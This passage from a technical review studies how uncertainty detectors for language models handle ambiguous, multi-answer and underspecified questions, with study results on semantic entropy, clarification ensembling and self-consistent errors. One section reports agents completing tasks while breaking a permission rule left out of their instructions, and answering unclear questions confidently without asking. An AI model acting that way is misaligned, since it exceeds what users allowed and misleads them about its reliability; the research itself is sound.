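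A consistency-based detector uses only the answers, so it can give the multi-answer question and the underspecified one the same score. If a model switches evenly among the three actors, its semantic entropy is 1.10 nats for either question. That score is a false alarm for the multi-answer question, where any of the three is correct, but it is useful for detecting the underspecified one. If the model always says Tom Holland, the entropy is zero for either question. This is harmless for the multi-answer question. But if people who ask "Who played Spider-Man?" have each actor in mind equally often, the answer is wrong for two-thirds of them, and the detector misses the error.

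### Three versions of each question

To find out which of these happens in practice, researchers need clear and unclear questions that are otherwise alike. In most datasets, the two kinds also differ in subject, difficulty and length of answer. *Why Don't You Know?* addresses this with three versions of every question. In the table, the first and third rows are shortened from an example in the study's prompts, and the second follows the same pattern.

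| Version | Question | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | Which Indo-Aryan language, spoken mainly in Jammu, joined India's list of recognised languages in 2003? | Dogri |
| Multi-answer | Name an Indo-Aryan language that India officially recognises. | Dogri, Hindi, Bengali or another on the list |
| Underspecified | Which Indo-Aryan language, spoken mainly in that region, does India officially recognise? | Which region do you mean? |

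The researchers began with 592 questions from MAQA. For the single-answer version, they picked one of the correct answers at random and had GPT-5 rewrite the question so that only this answer fitted. For the multi-answer version, GPT-5 turned a request for the whole list into a request for one item, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." For the underspecified version, it removed a detail from the single-answer question. Because that question had only one right answer, the missing detail is the only thing that makes the new version unclear, which separates the effect of underspecification from that of having several correct answers.

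Graduate students in machine learning then reviewed all three versions. They checked the single answers with Google searches and made sure that no reading of an underspecified question was clearly more likely than the others. They accepted 543 of the multi-answer questions as GPT-5 had written them, but only 348 of the underspecified ones. GPT-5 often removed too much, leaving little more than "Who said that?", or too little, so that the question still had a clear answer. The students edited 218 of the underspecified questions and rejected 26. If one version failed, the researchers dropped all three, which left 539 triplets.

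Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 answered the questions. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's on at least 98% of the answers sampled for each question type. An answer to a multi-answer question counted as correct if everything it named was on the list. For an underspecified question, the only correct response was to ask for the missing detail or decline to answer. Any definite answer counted as wrong, even if it came with a request for clarification.

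### How the detectors did

The study tested sixteen detectors in four settings. The first used only single-answer questions, where lack of knowledge is the only source of uncertainty, and the second used only multi-answer questions. The third mixed single-answer and underspecified questions, and the fourth used all three types. Underspecified questions appeared only in mixtures because nearly every response to them counted as wrong, leaving too few right answers for a detector to separate from wrong ones.

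The table gives the PRR of five of the detectors, averaged over the five models.

| Detector | Single-answer | Multi-answer | Single-answer and underspecified | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
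| Average similarity of samples | 0.555 | 0.395 | 0.372 | 0.336 |

Semantic density measures how much of the sampled answers' probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the model's main answer. It was the best of the sixteen detectors on single-answer questions, but it did worse than semantic entropy in the other three settings. A developer who chose a detector by its results on trivia would therefore pick semantic density, even though semantic entropy works better on mixed questions.

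Averaged over the models, every detector did worse on multi-answer questions than on single-answer ones, but the results varied widely between models. Semantic entropy's score fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama 3.3 70B but rose from 0.611 to 0.640 for Llama 3.1 8B. Four of the sixteen detectors improved for Llama 3.1 8B and seven improved for Qwen 2.5 14B, none by more than 0.064.

The study suggests this happens because a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and give it every time, while a larger model has learned several and alternates among them. That fits the earlier finding by Tomov and colleagues that semantic entropy got worse at ranking multi-answer questions as models grew. However, size can't fully explain the results, because every detector got worse for Gemma 3 12B, which is smaller than the Qwen model. When the test included all three question types, every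 detector did worse for all five models than it did on single-answer questions.

The PRR for stated confidence fell furthest on multi-answer questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, it dropped from 0.764 to 0.076, little better than rejecting answers at random. For GPT-4.1, it dropped from 0.855 to 0.295.

The multi-answer results for the strongest models are less certain for two reasons. GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on the single-answer questions and 44 on the multi-answer ones, so a few unusual cases could change its scores considerably. Some of those 44 may also not be errors. The students checked that each listed answer suited the question, but their guidelines didn't require them to check that the list was complete. A model with wide knowledge could give a valid answer that isn't on the list, and a detector that classed it as correct would be marked wrong.

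The researchers also ran a small test on two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI doesn't expose these models' token probabilities, so the test covered only five detectors that work from text. All five did worse for both models whenever the questions included more than one source of uncertainty. For GPT-5.4, the best detector on single-answer questions scored 0.745 on those questions, 0.392 on multi-answer questions, and 0.435 when underspecified questions were added to the single-answer ones. The score for stated confidence fell less, from 0.625 to 0.475 and 0.577 respectively. For GPT-5.6, counting the distinct meanings among the samples scored −0.029 on multi-answer questions, slightly worse than chance. The test left out semantic entropy, although the discrete version would have been possible.

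### Errors in opposite directions

A lower PRR shows that a score is less useful, but not whether it is too high or too low, so the researchers compared the scores of different groups of answers. Correct answers to multi-answer questions had higher uncertainty than correct answers to single-answer questions, as the $\ln N$ argument predicts, and many of their scores overlapped with those of wrong answers. Answers to underspecified questions had lower uncertainty than ordinary wrong answers. The models tended to pick one reading of the question and answer it confidently.

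"Too low" doesn't mean that the scores contain no trace of the missing detail. Gemma 3 12B never asked for clarification, so its results allow a simple calculation. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.804 on the single-answer questions and 0.734 when the underspecified ones joined them. The wrong answers in the mixture were 167 errors on single-answer questions and 539 answers to underspecified questions. Since AUROC is an average over pairs of right and wrong answers, the value for the underspecified questions alone must be

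$$\frac{706 \times 0.734 - 167 \times 0.804}{539} \approx 0.71$$

An answer to an underspecified question had higher semantic entropy than a correct answer about 71% of the time, compared with 80% for an ordinary error. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 71% and 73%, a very small difference. Semantic entropy gives a weaker warning than it should when a question is underspecified, but it performs well above chance.

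The two failures are hard to correct together. Raising the threshold for flagging an answer would leave more correct answers to multi-answer questions unflagged, but also more answers to underspecified questions. Lowering it would do the reverse. Computing semantic entropy over paraphrases of each question doesn't help much either. When Li and colleagues tried this on a balanced test, it separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with 50.2% accuracy, which is about chance.

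### Do models ask for the missing detail?

The models in *Why Don't You Know?* almost never responded to underspecified questions by asking for clarification or declining to answer. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 19 of the 539 questions (3.5%), Qwen 2.5 14B on four, and the other three models on none. But every model was instructed to answer in one sentence and to "Provide only the answer", which discourages asking for clarification. These rates probably understate how often the same models would ask or decline in an ordinary conversation.

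Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found similar behaviour on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. They had ten models answer the questions and, as a separate task, judge whether each one was ambiguous. When judging, most of the models correctly labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. When answering, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models asked clarifying questions most often, but in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

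Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't act on it, and suggest that training rewards direct answers. The claim that models recognise ambiguity needs some caution, because many of them also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. A model that labelled every question ambiguous would recognise 100% of the ambiguous ones. The models were also fairly old by the time of the study; the newest was GPT-4.1.

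Newer models, and some older ones, ask questions when the task allows it. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), every request was ambiguous, and models could ask a simulated user up to five questions before answering. Most models averaged between 1 and 1.5 turns of questions. GPT-4.1, which had asked nothing in the triplet test, averaged 1.2 turns and found the user's intended meaning 79% of the time. Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.4 turns and succeeded 84% of the time. K2-V2 hardly ever asked and succeeded only 39% of the time.

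The difference between GPT-4.1's two results suggests that a conversation's set-up matters at least as much as the model's age. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AM-Bench* with agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They took 48 computer tasks and made six versions of each in which the goal, the background information or the rules were ambiguous or missing. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3, attempted every version in each of four harnesses, the programs that pass a model its instructions and run its tools. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the underspecified runs in three harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth. Average rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models.

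Agents that don't ask for clarification can also look successful. When Huang and colleagues removed a rule about what the agent was allowed to do, agents still completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but they obeyed the missing rule in only 4.7% of runs. Some of these violations are unavoidable, since an agent can hardly ask about a rule that nothing in the task suggests. A missing goal is easier to notice. When the goal was removed, the completion rate fell from 77% to 14%, partly because some agents stopped to ask and got no reply.

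Agents sometimes ask unnecessary questions or too few. *LHAW* (2026) examined agents' questions to a simulated user, and a judge model found unnecessary ones in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked anything. Gemini models asked too little in 31% of such trials. Training can change this behavior. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained to seek clarification asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions. On a test that also included complete instructions, it chose correctly between asking and answering 84% of the time.

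Even when a model asks for clarification, its confidence may be barely lower than usual. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) used a game in which a model must identify the item a description refers to. GPT-5-mini sensibly asked for clarification more often in the harder cases (17%) than in the easiest (6%). When Qwen-72B had no option to ask, its confidence averaged 91%, and it was still 87% on the items where it later chose to ask. A detector based on that confidence would have rated those items almost as safe as the average item.

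### Ambiguous images

Images can produce the same false confidence. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an image of a bag that looks like a pouch. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, output "pouch" in every sample, so its semantic entropy was zero.

To see whether this was typical, they took the questions Qwen2.5-VL answered wrongly about VILP, a set of misleading images. They estimated how settled the model's internal representation of each image was by converting it into probabilities over words and computing their entropy. When that entropy was high, the sampled answers varied, so semantic entropy could be used to flag the errors. But nearly all the samples gave the same wrong answer when it was low. Drawing more samples doesn't help in such cases, because every sample starts from the same representation of the image.

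The proposed remedy is to make ten copies of the image with a little random noise, ask the model the same question about each, group the answers by meaning and measure how far apart the groups are. With noise added, the model in the example also answered "bag" and "pocket". On VILP, the new method had an AUROC of 0.650 for Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.535 for semantic entropy. For Gemma 3, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.665 and 0.660. On a second set of misleading images, the new method's AUROC was higher by 0.098 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.076 for Gemma 3.

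Unlike underspecified questions, the image questions in both sets have a right answer that is visible in the picture, but familiar associations point to a different one. The user has left nothing out, so a closer look at the image might be enough, with no need to ask for clarification.

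## Can a detector tell ambiguity from ignorance?

If a system could tell why a model was uncertain, it could respond accordingly. *Why Don't You Know?* recommends that it decline to answer or look the answer up when the model lacks knowledge, and ask the user to clarify an unclear question. When several answers are correct, it can give one of them. A single entropy score can't distinguish these cases, and the proof by Tomov and colleagues rules out recovering the epistemic part of the uncertainty from the model's answer probabilities alone. Any fix therefore needs information beyond those probabilities.

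Statisticians usually separate ambiguity from ignorance with an ensemble, treating disagreement between models as ignorance. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for a deployed language model because there is only one model. Disagreement between models is then zero by definition, so the standard formula classes all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the model lacks the fact.

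### Answering clarified versions of the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, kept the single model and varied the question instead. A second language model writes several clarified versions, each adding a detail that settles on one reading. The main model answers each version several times, and the program groups the answers by meaning and pools them. The entropy of the pool then splits into two parts:

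$$H(Y \mid x) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid x)}_{\text{disagreement between versions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H(Y \mid x, C)\big]}_{\text{average entropy within a version}}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $C$ the clarification and $Y$ the answer. Disagreement between versions estimates the aleatoric uncertainty caused by the unclear question. The uncertainty that remains within each version counts as epistemic.

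Suppose "Who played Spider-Man?" has two clarified versions, one about the 2002 film and one about the 2012 film. The model can correctly name the actor in the first film but not the second.

| Version | Tobey Maguire | Andrew Garfield | Tom Holland | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 film | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2012 film | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Both, pooled | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.04 |

The average entropy within a version is 0.35 nats, so disagreement between versions accounts for the other 0.69. The user should say which film they mean, and the system should also look up the 2012 cast.

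Because the pool contains no answers to the original question, a model that always answers "Tom Holland" when the question doesn't name a film would still have a pooled entropy of 1.04 here, even though its semantic entropy is zero. The method can therefore catch a model that consistently misreads a question. Failing to do so was the main weakness of ordinary detectors on the underspecified questions in the triplet test. The extra information the method uses is a list of possible readings, and the quality of the result depends on that list.

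The method gives the wrong result for a clear question with several correct answers. "Name one component of the fire triangle" needs no clarification, so every version is the same and the disagreement between them is zero. If a model answers heat, fuel and oxygen equally often, each version has 1.10 nats of entropy, and the method counts all of it as ignorance. This happens because the method assumes that unclear input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, as Hou and colleagues state. They also acknowledge that their epistemic term departs from the usual definition.

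The disagreement term separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.717 on 200 AmbigQA questions, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. On AmbigInst, whose tasks include vague instructions such as putting objects in order without saying by what property, the disagreement term scored 0.813 and semantic entropy scored 0.660.

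The AUROC rose to 0.898 when AmbigQA's own clarifications replaced GPT-4's. No deployed system would have those clarifications, but the improvement suggests that the hard part is thinking of the relevant interpretations. Many of the ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading a Wikipedia page or two.

To find wrong answers rather than unclear questions, Hou and colleagues used the whole pooled entropy and had the second model paraphrase the questions instead of clarifying them. The AUROC was 0.723 on real Google queries and 0.897 on GSM8K, compared with 0.638 and 0.882 for semantic entropy. These results don't show whether the epistemic term alone would find errors, as a detector of ignorance would need it to.

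The GSM8K experiment turned up a few unclear questions in a set of supposedly clear ones. In one problem, John spends six hours boating, three hours swimming and six hours watching shows, and "This was 30% of the time he spent." He spends 40% of his time sightseeing. If "this" means only the shows, the sightseeing took 8 hours. If "this" means all three activities, the sightseeing took 20 hours, which is the answer the dataset accepts.

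### Graded similarity and separate phrases

Two later methods keep the clarified versions but refine the measurement. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026) object to the grouping step because it forces a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. Answers can differ in degree, as when they describe a temperature as "extremely high", "somewhat high" or "moderate".

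Their method, spectral uncertainty, turns each answer into a vector and computes a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair. These similarities form a matrix. Dividing it by the number of answers gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ sum to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula:

$$S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

For two answers with similarity $k$, the eigenvalues are $(1+k)/2$ and $(1-k)/2$. Identical answers give an entropy of 0 and unrelated ones give 0.69, as with semantic entropy. But a similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, whereas semantic entropy could only be 0 or 0.69. To split the total entropy, the method computes $S$ for all the answers together and subtracts the average $S$ within each clarified version.

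On AmbigQA, spectral uncertainty detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.692 for Microsoft's Phi-4, compared with 0.635 for clarification ensembling. For Llama 4 Maverick, the scores were 0.604 and 0.595, a difference too small to mean much on 200 questions. Spectral uncertainty's advantage was much larger on AmbigInst, where it scored 0.864 compared with 0.717 for Phi-4, and 0.860 compared with 0.697 for Llama 4 Maverick.

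Walha and colleagues also used total uncertainty, rather than just the epistemic part, to predict wrong answers. For Phi-4 on TriviaQA, total uncertainty scored 0.919 and semantic entropy 0.847. The comparison favors their spectral method, which could draw up to 100 answers per question and used clarifications written by GPT-4o, while semantic entropy had ten answers and no clarifications. On real Google queries, a similarity-based method without clarifications scored slightly higher than the spectral method for Phi-4, at 0.828 against 0.816.

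A user can't tell from a score for the whole question which part to fix. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) therefore divides the disagreement term among the phrases of the question. In its method, ShaQ, a language model picks out the ambiguous phrases and writes possible readings of each, and the main model answers under every combination of readings. For any set of phrases $A$, the value $v(A)$ is the average drop in entropy from settling what those phrases mean.

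The method then gives each phrase its Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who contribute jointly. It averages what the phrase adds over every order in which someone could settle the phrases. With two phrases, the first one's share is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\{1\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

In an example from Lee and colleagues, a man in a suit enters a bank, and the model is asked whether he came to deposit something. The man may be a customer or a robber, and the bank may be a financial bank or a riverbank. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and the model answers yes only for a customer at a financial bank. The entropy of its answer is then 0.56 nats. Clarifying one phrase lowers the entropy by 0.22 on average, and clarifying both lowers it to zero. Each phrase's share is the average of the drop when it is clarified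 first and the drop when it is clarified last, $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.22) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.56 - 0.22) = 0.28$, so the two shares add up to 0.56. A simpler rule that counts only the drop when a phrase is clarified last would give each phrase about 0.35, and the shares would add up to more than the total entropy.

ShaQ generates the readings of each phrase independently, so an unlikely combination, such as a bank robber on a riverbank, counts as much as a likely one, such as a customer at a counter. Even so, it did well on AmbiEnt, a set of sentence pairs in which ambiguity affects whether one sentence follows from the other. With GPT-5.4-mini, its AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.777, compared with 0.554 for clarification ensembling. The two methods were closer on AmbigQA, where ShaQ scored higher with GPT-4 (0.658 to 0.607) but slightly lower with GPT-5.4-mini (0.636 to 0.646).

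To test whether the phrase scores are useful, Lee and colleagues had a language model play a user who rewrites an ambiguous question after seeing a detector's output. The model changed 5.5 words on average with ShaQ and between 6.5 and 7.5 with scores for the whole question. Rewriting reduced entropy very little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 nats with ShaQ and by nearly as much with plain semantic entropy. In a more encouraging example from a medical interview, ShaQ flagged "pretty dark", a patient's description of phlegm, and the doctor next asked whether there was blood in it.

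Both studies also reran clarification ensembling on AmbigQA. Its AUROC ranged from 0.595 to 0.646, well below the original 0.717, and its lead over semantic entropy, where that was also tested, shrank from 17 points to between 3 and 14. Clarification still looks like the right approach for underspecified questions, but it detects subtle ambiguity only moderately well. Like the original method, neither refinement handles clear questions with several correct answers. The fire-triangle question contains no ambiguous phrase for ShaQ to detect, and the spectral method would count the variety of answers as ignorance.

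### Putting earlier answers into the prompt

Iterative prompting, which Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant for questions with several correct answers. It adds one of the model's earlier answers to the prompt, asks the question again and checks whether the new answer depends on the old one. According to Tomov and colleagues, the idea is that a model that knows the answer is less likely to change it after seeing a wrong one. The added answer should therefore sway a guess easily but not affect variation among correct answers.

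*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), which adapts the method to computer programs, follows the same steps: sample, append a response to the prompt, sample again, group the responses and compute the mutual information. For two successive answers, this is

$$MI = \sum_{y_1, y_2} p(y_1, y_2) \ln \frac{p(y_1, y_2)}{p(y_1)\,p(y_2)}$$

where $p(y_1, y_2)$ is the probability of getting $y_1$ first and then $y_2$ with $y_1$ in the prompt. If the second answer doesn't depend on the first, the ratio is always 1 and the score is zero.

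Suppose a model is asked for the target of sotorasib. It first answers KRAS G12C or KRAS G12D with equal probability, but when one of these answers is added to the prompt, it repeats that answer 90% of the time. Its score is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 = 0.37$ nats. A model that has learned the fire triangle and picks among the three components without being influenced by the answer in the prompt scores zero, as intended.

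But a knowledgeable model might respond to an earlier "heat" by naming a different component. If it never repeats the component in the prompt and chooses evenly between the other two, its score is $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41 nats, which is higher than the guessing model's score. The method also can't flag an error that the model makes every time, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the first answer, which is zero in that case.

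Tomov and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic, citing research on how models handle prompts that contradict what they have learned. In their tests, iterative prompting performed almost the same as semantic entropy. Across six models, its concordance was 0.69 to 0.90 on TriviaQA, 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA\* and 0.56 to 0.66 on AmbigQA\*.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also found it weak at predicting wrong answers to AmbigQA questions, with a PRR of 0.014 for Qwen3 14B. Ambiguity may not be the whole reason, since the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B was about 0.16 on both the ambiguous and the clear questions in AmbigQA, compared with 0.747 on TriviaQA.

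### Predicting ambiguity first

Staliūnaitė and colleagues' own remedy is to train a classifier that estimates the probability $\hat{a}$ that a question is ambiguous. They also train two error predictors, $E_a$ for ambiguous questions and $E_u$ for clear ones, and combine their outputs:

$$\hat{c} = (1 - \hat{a})\,E_u(s) + \hat{a}\,E_a(s)$$

where $s$ is one or more uncertainty scores and a higher $\hat{c}$ means a more likely error. The extra information comes from labels on thousands of training questions. For comparison, they also used the true label, 0 or 1, in place of $\hat{a}$. These are the results for Qwen3 14B, as PRR:

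| Uncertainty score | Dataset | No ambiguity information | True labels | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Iterative prompting | AmbigQA | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Iterative prompting | TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| All six scores together | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
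| All six scores together | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

The paper reports gains of more than 10 points for some individual scores, including 12 points for semantic entropy on TriviaQA. For Qwen3 14B on these two datasets, only predicted labels produced gains that large, and true labels added at most 7 points. Gains were also small when the error predictors already had all six scores. In that setting, predicted labels raised the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B by only 0.001 on each dataset.

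Oddly, the classifier's guess at the ambiguity label works better than the label itself. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that this is because a probability carries more information than a yes or no. They may be right, but the extra information may not be about ambiguity, because the classifier works from uncertainty scores and other measurements of the model's behaviour, which can also contain signs of error.

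The results for the clear AmbigQA questions support this second explanation. These questions all have the same true label, so adding it doesn't change their ranking, and semantic entropy's PRR within this group stayed at 0.538. With predicted labels, the PRR rose to 0.594. Human annotators judged none of these questions ambiguous, so the improvement must come from something other than ambiguity that the classifier picked up.

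The classifier is also not very good at predicting ambiguity. For Llama 3.1 8B, individual uncertainty scores predicted ambiguity in AmbigQA with an AUROC of about 0.54, barely above chance, while predictions from the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. Across five models, the full classifier's AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.73 on AmbigQA, but only about 0.62 on TriviaQA.

One example is "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", where the answer could be 256 in total or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. The classifier estimated a 53% chance that this question was ambiguous, compared with 44% for a question about the number of lines in a sonnet. In a variant that adjusts a single error predictor's score for ambiguity, the estimated chance of error on the Pac-Man question fell from 74% to zero. The classifier barely separated the two questions, so its estimate is weak evidence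 for such a large adjustment.

The "true" labels for TriviaQA are a language model's judgments. The earlier estimate that about 16% of the dataset is ambiguous comes from *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026), in which Qwen3 4B classified 1,000 TriviaQA questions and flagged 15.9% as underspecified. One of the flagged questions was who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride", which are different pieces, by Mendelssohn and Wagner.

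On questions with known labels, that classifier was right only 71% to 77% of the time. If it mislabelled clear questions at a similar rate, it would flag more than 16% of a dataset with no unclear questions. The estimate is therefore very rough. Staliūnaitė and colleagues labelled TriviaQA with a similar procedure, but their published accuracies imply that a much larger share of the questions, about 48%, were labelled ambiguous. Qwen3 14B was right on 75.9% of the clear questions, 67.5% of the ambiguous ones and 71.9% overall.

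Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their settings using the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they report results on, which they acknowledge may inflate the scores. Their third dataset, NATCONFQA, has 434 yes-or-no questions, some with conflicting evidence. True labels raised semantic entropy's PRR there from 0.086 to 0.968, almost entirely because both yes and no counted as correct when the evidence conflicted, so the label alone was enough to tell that the answer would be marked right.

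The same scoring rule determines which users this method could help. AmbigQA counts an answer as correct if it fits any accepted reading of the question. For example, the most common rock in the Earth's crust can be granite, which dominates the continents, or mafic rock, which dominates the ocean floor. Because the rule treats an unclear question like one with several correct answers, the method can learn to raise fewer false alarms when correct answers vary. To do the same for clear questions, such as the one about the fire triangle, it would need training labels that mark questions with several correct answers. Training with this scoring rule would not teach the method to warn someone who was asking about the ocean floor and got "granite", because that answer counts as correct.

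## How often do models repeat the same wrong answer?

Separating ambiguity from ignorance helps only when a model's answers vary. If a model gives the same false answer every time, there is no variation to attribute to either cause.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined and counted these errors. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled fifteen more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all sixteen answers had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if even one differed.

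The comparison covered five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, all tested on trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes, but repeated sampling misses a larger share of them.

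The number of wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample depends on the sampling settings. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9, all fifteen samples repeat it 21% of the time. At 0.95, they do so 46% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes this more likely. For a one-token answer, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. The chance that all fifteen samples give the more likely answer then rises from 4% to 40%. *HACK* (2025) reports the same effect for Mistral models, which produced more hallucinations that looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent would probably vary at a temperature of 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used.

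*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models were wrong on questions where every sampled answer had the same meaning. Qwen3 8B was wrong on 44% of these questions in a Chinese question set and 25% in TriviaQA. Baidu's ERNIE 21B was wrong on 23% and 14%, respectively.

### Detectors on the two kinds of error

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built one test set in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error and another with the same number of inconsistent errors. Both had the same number of correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

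| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Across four models and both datasets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition. If every self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, no correct answer can rank as less suspect. The best a correct answer can do is tie, which counts as half a success, so the AUROC is half the share of correct answers that also have zero entropy. If that share is 92%, the AUROC is 0.46. (It can rise slightly above 0.5 in practice, presumably because the detector's own ten samples sometimes vary where the original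 sixteen answers did not.)

The other rows are more informative, because Tan and colleagues didn't choose the errors by token probability, P(True) or activations. All these methods still did worse on self-consistent errors. For Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, token probability's score fell to 0.46, so it tended to rank the errors as more reliable than correct answers. The probes held up best, but their scores fell further when they were trained on questions from a different dataset. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model's own activations may not contain enough information to identify these errors. The activations do contain some, since a probe score of 0.79 is well above chance.

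### Why a good average can hide the gap

If a test contains both kinds of error and the correct answers are the same for each, its overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A = w\,A_{\text{self}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{inc}}$$

where $w$ is the share of errors that are self-consistent. The next table is a calculation from the published figures for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, not a measurement. It assumes that the correct answers in the two test sets are comparable.

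| Detector | 20% of errors self-consistent | 60% self-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Average token probability | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Semantic entropy ranks first in one column and last in the other. It falls behind token probability once about 27% of the errors are self-consistent, and behind P(True) at about 42%. A method can have an overall score of 0.80 and still have no ability to detect a fifth of the errors.

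A detector's average AUROC can fall as models get larger, even if it gets no worse at detecting either kind of error. Suppose a small model makes 250 errors and a larger model makes 100, and 50 of each model's errors are self-consistent. With the figures above, semantic entropy's AUROC drops from 0.80 on the small model to 0.67 on the larger one, although the larger model is more accurate.

Results for a more recent model fit this pattern. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 for GPT-5.4 on seven datasets. Part of the problem was that semantic entropy grouped answers using a similarity threshold instead of an entailment test, and two long summaries that differ in one figure can easily pass such a threshold. On the financial summaries, where 99% of the hallucinated cases formed a single group, a measure based on graded similarity scored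 0.750 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.492 for semantic entropy. The summaries evidently varied, so the 99% overstates how often the models repeated exactly the same error.

### Newer models and reasoning

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. Each participant drew 50 answers per question. Ding then ran a small follow-up with Anthropic's Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 questions. The table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. "High agreement" means that at least 80% of the sampled answers were the same.

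| Model | Majority answer correct, all questions | Correct when agreement is high |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% |

GPT-4.1's samples reached high agreement on 77% of the questions, but 48% of those answers were wrong. High agreement raised the probability that an answer was correct by only four percentage points, compared with 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 had high agreement most often, on 88% of the questions, but was less accurate than Sonnet.

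Some of that agreement comes from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every ordering for only 56% of the questions, so the model was partly repeating a position on the list. A few questions also seem to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer key. The 48% error rate is for hard multiple-choice questions and shouldn't be applied to ordinary factual ones.

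Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested what this does to errors by turning reasoning on and off in the same two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

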